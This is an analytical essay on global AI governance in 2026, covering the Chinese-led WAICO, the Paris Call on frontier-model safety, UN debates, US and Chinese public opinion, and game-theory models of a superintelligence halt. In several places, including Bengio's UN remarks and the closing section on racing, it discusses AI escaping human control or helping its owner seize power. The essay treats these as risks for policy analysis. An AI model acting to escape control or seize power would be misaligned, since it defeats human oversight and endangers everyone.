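China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. The proposal was a year old, so the American order cannot have prompted it, but the order helped China's case.

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among WAICO's founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries soon joined, including Iran and Vietnam. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's population. The true figure is closer to 40 per cent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

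The organisation's stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It plans to train people in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers and support the UN's work on AI. China has offered 5,000 training places (CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026)). The founding agreement provides for a council to make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai to carry them out.

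China offered most of these governments help on the assumption that they were entitled to AI, which the United States had not done. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, questions whether the organisation's members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards, since most have little AI expertise of their own. It is too early to tell, as China became the first member to ratify the agreement only in November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as still preparing to operate fully.

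### The Paris Call

Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration about the safety of the most capable models. The list of signatories is uncertain. Canada's government named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and said others could still sign, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Dutch list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Those three may have signed late, but that does not explain why the Dutch list has only nine companies and omits Japan's Sakana AI.

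Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral are on both lists. The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways to shut the models down, including during training. They will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Everyone agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a formal mechanism for sharing them would help.

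The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on how dangerous a model may be. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The text also omits Macron's own complaint from June. It calls for AI that is "widely available to all", but no government or company promises to keep a model available or to give notice before withdrawing it. American companies could hardly have promised that while Lutnick could order another shutdown.

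None of the nine governments on the Dutch list was among the 37 early members of the Chinese-led organisation. India and Singapore were on neither list. Singapore's use of a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence of its diplomatic loyalties.

### The United Nations

Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai, and on 22 September he urged governments to regulate AI in his last annual address to the General Assembly (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). The Security Council met with the heads of AI companies the next day. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also spoke, and warned of AI that works outside human control, a danger he said "none can contain alone".

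The United States rejected international controls at the UN Security Council meeting and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). In 1946 the United States, then the leader in nuclear weapons, had proposed international control of them, and its rival, the Soviet Union, had refused. Both positions in 2026 suited the governments that took them, because international limits would bind American companies most, and China could support the principle of shared governance without yet agreeing to any particular inspection or limit.

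Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution to make it binding.

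### Pakistan's warning

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made the case for poorer countries in September. He called for human control over AI but warned against technological exclusion, and backed the Chinese-led organisation (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). Pakistan is concerned that measures adopted in the name of safety can become a way to deny technology to countries that do not yet have it.

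Pakistan has experience of depending on foreign technology. In 1976 Canada stopped supplying fuel for a reactor in Karachi because Pakistan would not accept stricter nuclear controls. Pakistan also stayed out of the non-proliferation treaty, under which most members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear power.

The same history supports concerns about dangerous technology spreading. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. AI models can spread faster, because anyone can copy a model file in hours, whereas a centrifuge plant takes years to build. The Paris Call acknowledged the risk that users will strip the safeguards from downloaded models, but it also aimed to preserve the benefits of open models.

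Supplying a model over the internet avoids much of that risk, because the company can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker. But Macron objected to this same ability to cut off access. The more control a supplier keeps for safety, the more its customers depend on the supplier and on the government that regulates it.

The June order gives some support to Pakistan's suspicion. It restricted access by nationality, so it shut out British safety testers and Anthropic's foreign engineers but would have let an American criminal keep access. Officials who feared foreign spies might answer that nationality was the only test they could apply quickly. The United States also restored worldwide access to Fable 5 within three weeks, so it does not seem to have had a settled policy of keeping other countries behind.

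Clearer rules would help tell the two motives apart. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted the process to be set out in law and based on technical facts. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder). A rule that met both demands would let a foreign customer see why it had lost access and how it could regain it.

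In the Security Council in November, Pakistan called for guardrails against an AI arms race and for continued human control of nuclear weapons, as Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports. Pakistan might accept stricter safety rules in exchange for dependable access to AI, much as other countries accepted nuclear inspections. So far nobody has offered that trade. The Paris Call asks for safety measures without guaranteeing access, and the Chinese-led organisation promises help with access but has not said what members must do to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

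## Public opinion and national culture in the United States and China

In 2026 Pakistan worried about being shut out of AI, American officials worried about foreign spies using it, and Chinese officials worried about an American cyber weapon. Each country's position explains much of the difference. But people in some countries are also far more hopeful about AI than people in others, and some scholars think national ways of thinking affect which dangers a government notices.

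### Nuclear power in two countries

*Containing the Atom* (2009), by Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared pictures of a desirable future built on technology. Officials write these pictures into laws, budgets and national projects, so they last longer than ordinary opinions.

Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as a responsible regulator that would contain a potentially runaway technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and again after Chernobyl, Americans argued about whether anyone could contain the risk, while South Korea kept building and had 20 reactors by 2009.

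Cost and need could explain much of this without any shared picture of the future. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, before the accident, because construction had become expensive and electricity demand was growing more slowly. South Korea has almost no oil or gas of its own.

China's 2017 AI plan resembles the South Korean imaginary because it presents AI as a way to make the country richer and better run. In the United States, President Biden's rules on testing AI fit the idea of containment. President Trump's race for dominance did not, but his government's June 2026 order to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 did. An imaginary that lasts for decades cannot explain policies that changed direction twice in a year and a half. Jasanoff later stressed that several imaginaries can compete within one country, which fits the American record better but makes the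 theory harder to test.

### How hopeful people are

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group had been.

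Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that about half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Pew did not survey China.

The polling company Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2022, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data from the Stanford University institute HAI, shows that the Chinese share had risen by nine points by 2025. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI that year. In China, 78 per cent expected AI to save them time, compared with 56 per cent worldwide. Only a third of Americans expected it to improve their jobs.

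A survey about regulation found a much smaller difference. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2022) | 35% agree | 78% agree |
| The same question (Ipsos, 2024) | 39% agree | 83% agree |
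| AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025) | 5.40 on average | 5.59 on average |
| Should rules aim at safety or innovation? (same survey) | Clear preference for safety | Slight lean to safety, not statistically significant |
| Should rules be national or international? (same survey) | No clear preference | National |

Chinese respondents were more hopeful about AI than American respondents and at least as keen to regulate it, so a public can expect a technology to do a lot of good and still want the government to control it.

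### Online panels and censorship

The American figures from Pew are the most reliable of these. Pew recruits its panel at random, and in the years when it surveyed entirely online, it gave tablets to people without internet at home. Ipsos uses online volunteers and warns that in China they are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. About a fifth of Chinese people do not use the internet. Stanford HAI says the Chinese data for 2025 may not appear in Ipsos's own reports, which would make them hard to check.

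Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese sample has a similar problem. They classed 46 per cent of it as highly educated. Pollsters usually correct for this by giving some answers more weight than others, but no Chinese answer had a weight below 0.75, so highly educated people still made up at least 34 per cent of the weighted sample (0.75 × 46). In China's 2020 census, about 15 per cent of the population had been to college. The categories may not match exactly, but farmers and older workers probably had too little weight.

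Many respondents did not read carefully. One question included an instruction to ignore its apparent subject and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". In China 31 per cent of respondents failed this test, as did 43.5 per cent in the United States. The main results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded them.

Censorship is a more serious difficulty, because people may hide what they think. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much they hide. One group sees three harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group's average is 1.5 and the second's is 2.1, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China for a study published in 2024. More than 90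 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50 and 70 per cent in the list experiments.

People in China probably conceal their views on chatbots less than their views on the Party. But the government has made AI a national goal, so some may treat a question about AI as a question about the government. Censors can also shape opinions before a survey takes place, by limiting what people hear about AI accidents and misuse. Respondents would then answer truthfully, and a list experiment would detect no concealment.

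### Growth, trust and the news

Since 2000, income per person after inflation has grown more than fivefold in China and by about a third in the United States. A 45-year-old Chinese worker has seen new technology and better pay arrive together throughout their career. Lundgren and Tallberg think this experience could explain why China and India showed the weakest preference for safety over innovation. It would also explain the optimism in Indonesia and Malaysia, whose economies are growing fast but whose religions and political systems are very different from China's. The same may be true of South Korea, which is rich today but where many people remember when it was poor.

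Optimism about AI does not track economic growth so well in India and Thailand. India's economy is growing quickly, yet nervousness about AI rose by 14 points there between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country Ipsos surveyed. Thais are among the most optimistic people in the survey, although their economy has grown slowly in recent years.

Distrust of government may also add to American alarm about AI, but it does not reliably produce alarm elsewhere. Only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the countries Stanford HAI lists, compared with 54 per cent worldwide and 81 per cent in Singapore. Stanford HAI gives no figure for China. Trust was also below average in South Korea, at 46 per cent, yet South Koreans were among the least worried people in the world.

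News coverage may also affect attitudes toward AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds that Canadians, Australians and Britons, like Americans, are more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most countries. This may be because they read and watch much of the same media, or because they live in rich countries with slow growth. In China, Jing Zeng and colleagues found that companies and political bodies dominated discussion of AI on the social network WeChat, and that the discussion was mostly positive. These findings don't show how much the coverage changed people's minds and how much it reflected what they already thought.

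Familiarity with AI only partly explains how people feel about it. Regular use might have made Chinese employees comfortable with AI, since more than 80 per cent of those in a University of Melbourne survey said they regularly used it at work. But young Americans have heard more about AI than older Americans, and they have become more worried.

Growth seems the best single explanation because it applies to the most countries. Chinese culture would not explain why Indonesians and Malaysians are also optimistic.

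### Experiments with messages

If opinions about AI rest on deep national attitudes, a short message should not change them much. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in 2018 in a survey of 2,000 American adults, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the others also read a short news article:

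| Article | Message | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Arms race risk | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

Respondents then judged the statement that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also judged the statement that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

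Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The nationalist article had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read about a race in the introduction.

That single effect is weak evidence. Hawking's article gave much the same warning about war and had almost no effect, so readers may have been reacting to Musk himself. Testing three articles on two statements also produces six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level is about 26 per cent, assuming the comparisons are independent.

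A better-supported finding is that many respondents did not see military investment and cooperation as alternatives. Americans weakly agreed with statements supporting each, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05. However, only 29 per cent of those who agreed with cooperation also agreed with more military investment.

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which 10,800 American and British participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

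Lundgren and Tallberg showed each participant nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. They randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure the effect of each one.

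A proposal that aimed at safety was about 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that aimed at innovation. The other two features had about a quarter as much effect. The effect of safety was largest in Britain and Germany and smallest in China and India. In China it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072), but it became significant when the researchers did not adjust for age, gender and education. Chinese respondents may therefore have had a small preference for safety.

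The wording of such questions strongly affects the answers. Lundgren and Tallberg contrasted innovation with "people's safety against AI harms", and respondents favoured safety. An Ipsos survey for Google contrasted advances in science and medicine with protecting industries through regulation, and 58 per cent of respondents worldwide chose the advances. A politician could cite either result as what the public wants.

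### What each side means by "AI safety"

The Chinese word for safety also means security. Chinese officials tend to treat development as part of security because they see a backward country as unsafe. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety rules to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster with confidence.

Americans disagree about what "AI safety" means. Many researchers at the leading companies use the term to mean preventing a model from escaping control or helping someone build a weapon, while some Republicans have taken it to mean censorship. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

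Bill Drexel, an American analyst, thinks the important difference is how institutions handle danger. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), he argues that despite the Chinese government's regulations, China's "deficient safety culture" is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI that either country can influence. In a 2023 essay that began with Chernobyl, he and Hannah Kelley had similarly argued that a system in which officials hide bad news is prone to accidents. Drexel concludes that the United States may do more for safety by getting other countries to use American AI than by negotiating limited agreements with China.

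Some evidence supports his concern. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on AI, graded seven AI companies on safety. It failed the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and gave the best American company a C+. But the grades depended heavily on what companies published about themselves, and Chinese companies are less used to publishing such information.

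Chinese experts have replied partly by criticising American secrecy. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued in Paris in February 2025 that outsiders could examine China's open models but nobody could see what the closed American ones were doing. Yoshua Bengio, who was on the same panel, agreed that openness made problems easier to spot but said it also gave the technology to criminals. Five months later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The framework shows that influential Chinese researchers share the American concern, though it does not show how Chinese companies behave when a deadline is near.

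Drexel's policy does not follow from his diagnosis. American exports might make other countries safer, but they would not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory, and a company under pressure to catch up has more reason to skip tests. The most widely discussed AI incident of summer 2026 involved American companies, which also weakened the contrast he draws.

### From voters to foreign policy

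American politicians often cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The paper argues that this reasoning has narrowed what governments are willing to consider.

Polls suggest that the American public is calmer than Washington about China's progress in AI, as it was about Soviet progress after Sputnik. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was. Yet only 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead. That share was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats, and more than twice as high among people over 65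 as among those under 30.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* gives a different impression from Pew's polling. Part of the disagreement may come from which answers pollsters count, because another 34 per cent told Pew that leading was somewhat important.

Several polls in 2026 made people choose between safety and the race, or compared support for the two.

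| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, April | Most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead |
| Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, March | AI guardrails had more support than leading China in technology |
| AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), June | Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent, and beat a ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21 |

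Some of the polls' sponsors had a stake in the results. The poll that Jones reported was for a campaign by artists and musicians whose work AI threatens, and the AI Policy Institute argues for regulation. But the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* also reports that support for federal oversight varied with the wording, from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question. Support was lowest when the question was about national security testing.

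More neutral surveys have found similar views. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. Sixty-five per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 5 per cent expected AI to be good for relations with China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polls in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

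It is much harder to show that these opinions influenced foreign policy. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38 per cent in late 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. Over the same period the US government adopted Biden's safety order, revoked it, declared a race for dominance and opened talks with China. Public concern hardly changed, so it cannot explain why policy changed so much. Between June 2025 and June 2026 concern rose by only two points, which is within the margin of error, even though Claude Mythos was announced in April 2026.

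Public opinion has influenced domestic AI rules more than export controls or summits, because Congress votes on domestic rules. The senators who dropped the proposed ban on state AI laws in July 2025 had to answer to governors, parents and local newspapers. Presidents decide on export controls and summits largely alone, and few people choose a president because of either. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people surveyed in 15 countries placed AI among their main concerns for the next five years. That is a large share for a new subject, but many voters still care more about other issues.

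A president also pays most attention to his own supporters. Trump's supporters care more than other Americans about leading in AI, so the national majority for stricter rules put less pressure on him than its size suggests. Technology investors worked against that majority too, by backing Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict regulation.

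Chinese leaders face no such elections, but they watch public opinion. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, whose work the Wilson Center (2024) discusses, has studied how the government sometimes suppresses nationalist protests and sometimes allows them. Allowing them can strengthen its position in negotiations with other countries, because it can tell foreign diplomats that its people would not accept a concession. Any public anger over the new American chip controls did not stop Xi from meeting Trump in November 2026, so either it was limited or he could ignore it.

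The US Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test of whether voters can affect AI policy towards China. Democrats, whose voters care least about leading in AI, will be able to hold hearings and refuse to fund programmes they dislike, but they won't be able to make a president negotiate with China.

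## A proposed halt to superintelligence and whether it could serve each state's interest

On 22 October 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that also grades AI companies on safety, organised the appeal.

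The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people signed it. In 2023 the institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the newer proposal has no fixed end date. It also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or who would stop a government that went ahead anyway.

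Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democratic Congress taking office in January could pass some AI legislation, though Trump may resist it.

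The usual objection to such a ban is that a country that stops will lose to one that does not. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. The institute warned that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues replied that a halt could serve a state's own interest, provided its leaders were frightened enough of losing control of the technology.

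### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

The objection assumes that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the situation is closer to a trust game. The paper's payoffs are below, with state A's first. Only the ranking of the numbers is meant to be realistic.

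| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Only A races | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Only B races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promises do not help, because each side would gain by breaking them.

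In the trust game, A does best by matching B's choice. If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once both governments expect it, but so is a race. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is more than one in three.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn one game into the other in three steps. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing makes a catastrophe more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain as much power as it hopes. Then they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could make AI safer and war less likely. After the first two steps, racing alone and mutual restraint have the same payoff, so the preference for restraint depends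 on the third. Anyone who doubts that the United States and China could cooperate that well has little reason to accept the payoff of 5.

### How the model works

Roussel and colleagues tried to calculate how much a government would have to fear superintelligence before it preferred to stop. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause, and one of them then builds superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1. Each state's best choice depends on four quantities.

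| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | How far the frontrunner is ahead; at 0 the two are level |
| Winner's advantage (W) | How much a state loses by safely coming second, which is worth 1 − W; at 1 the winner takes everything |
| Cost of losing control (C) | How bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, compared with the value of a safe win |
| Technical uncertainty (σ) | How much luck affects who wins |

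A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is an assumed 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both countries, a risk that is absent if the winner paused. If both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the two are level. One of them therefore still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, only more carefully, whereas the signatories of the 2025 statement wanted nobody to build it until their two conditions were met.

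Depending on the numbers, the two states end up in one of four situations. In "safe harmony", both pause. In "trust", both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race. In "subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In "preemption", both race, even if they know racing may ruin them.

### Calculating a threshold

Suppose a state's rival has paused. According to the paper's appendix, the state should pause too if

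C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

Here 1 − s, the risk of catastrophe from racing, is 0.15. L is the state's chance of losing if both states pause, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures the speed the state gains by racing.

If two states are level, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, then L is 0.5, B is 1.5 and e^(−1.5) is about 0.223. The threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59.

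The same result follows from comparing the odds. If both states pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. That leaves a 69.5 per cent chance of a safe win, 19.5 points more than if both pause, and a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good.

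If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the loser still gets 0.3 and the threshold drops to 0.81. A state that could accept coming second has less reason to risk racing. The paper's maps of the four situations show the same shift. A second formula gives the much higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival is racing.

| Two level states, σ = 0.1 | Winner's advantage of 1 | Winner's advantage of 0.7 |
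|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.59 | C below 0.81 |
| Both pause if each trusts the other | 1.59 to 8.86 | 0.81 to 5.91 |
| Both pause regardless | C above 8.86 | C above 5.91 |

In this model, an American ban with no Chinese counterpart would therefore make sense only to leaders who put the cost above 8.86, or above 5.91 if second place is tolerable. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody might put it far higher, while an official who imagines something like a bad industrial accident would put it below 1.

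Subversion arises when one state is well ahead. With a gap of 0.2 and a winner's advantage of 1, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states pause. The leader should pause whatever its rival does once the cost exceeds 1.35, but the laggard should keep racing until the cost reaches 3.56, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

### How far to trust the result

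Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, also work with the Future of Life Institute. When leaders at the United Nations called for a slower race in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this in *Statement* on the institute's behalf but asked for practical solutions. The paper's formulas follow from its assumptions, so the connection to the institute matters mainly for how the authors chose those assumptions.

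The 15 per cent risk is their own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. These surveys were about advanced AI in general, so they cannot show how much danger racing adds.

In the model, lowering the risk to 5 per cent raises the threshold for two states that are level only from 1.59 to 2.93, because the model uses the same number for the risk of racing and the speed it brings, so a safer race is also a slower one. If a state could race just as fast at a risk of 5 per cent, the threshold would be 6.8, and at 1 per cent it would be about 38. A government that believes it can race both quickly and safely therefore has a strong reason to do so, and many advocates of racing believe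 something like that.

The assumption that pausing removes all risk favours a halt, because even a careful project could lose control of a superintelligence. The choice between pausing and racing is also too simple, since the slowdown that Amodei announced in September 2026 was neither. Roussel and colleagues expect that such a middle course, if included as an option, would be the best choice in a narrow range of circumstances.

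The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, though the paper acknowledges that a governing party may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term safety. That September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while the US president refused to, and it is hard to say whose decision represented the United States.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a halt more likely. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 safety order, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. But Trump had revoked the order and renamed the American institute before their paper appeared. Roussel and colleagues may be right that fear is growing, since it rose again in 2026, but their examples do not show a steady rise.

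### The case for staying ahead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most persuasive case for racing to build superintelligence, because he based it on safety. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote. He argued that if the United States were far enough ahead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage to make its systems safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. If it were level with China, in his view, waiting would be too risky.

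There are other reasons to hurry. Advanced AI might cure diseases, and people who are ill now would benefit from having it sooner. Safety researchers also learn more from studying powerful models than weak ones, and may need those models' help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present these arguments fairly before disagreeing with them. They decline to say whether a state should hold back if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. This is a large concession, because advocates of racing have exactly that case in mind.

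Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead large enough to give up some of it for safety work, but the American lead is only a matter of months. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, doubt that export controls can do more than delay China, which has skilled engineers and will eventually have the chips. They add that ten times the computing power brings much less than ten times the performance, which makes it hard for the leader to pull away. Spies could shorten the lead further. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, found that Soviet agents obtained key ideas even from the Manhattan Project, and he concludes that a rival would stay close behind and leave very little time for safety work.

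The leading state must also be willing to use its lead for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Aschenbrenner feared that China would use superintelligence to make a dictatorship permanent, but Rendall et al. point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States.

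Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 was close to Aschenbrenner's plan. He wanted the industry to slow down and Washington to deny China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. The hostility is easy to understand, because under the plan China would have to accept permanent second place while the leader slowed down. In Roussel's model too, a wider gap makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

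### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races to superintelligence could be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races.

The risk of war comes mainly from fear. If Chinese leaders believed that an American laboratory was months from total military superiority, they might attack its data centres first. Disputes over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would become even more dangerous. But Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over work that might turn out to be harmless. They think leaders are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of losing control of the technology.

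Their third danger is the most important, because winning the race does not remove it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that speed makes it worse, because if companies develop AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could help its owner seize power, or frighten a rival into attacking.

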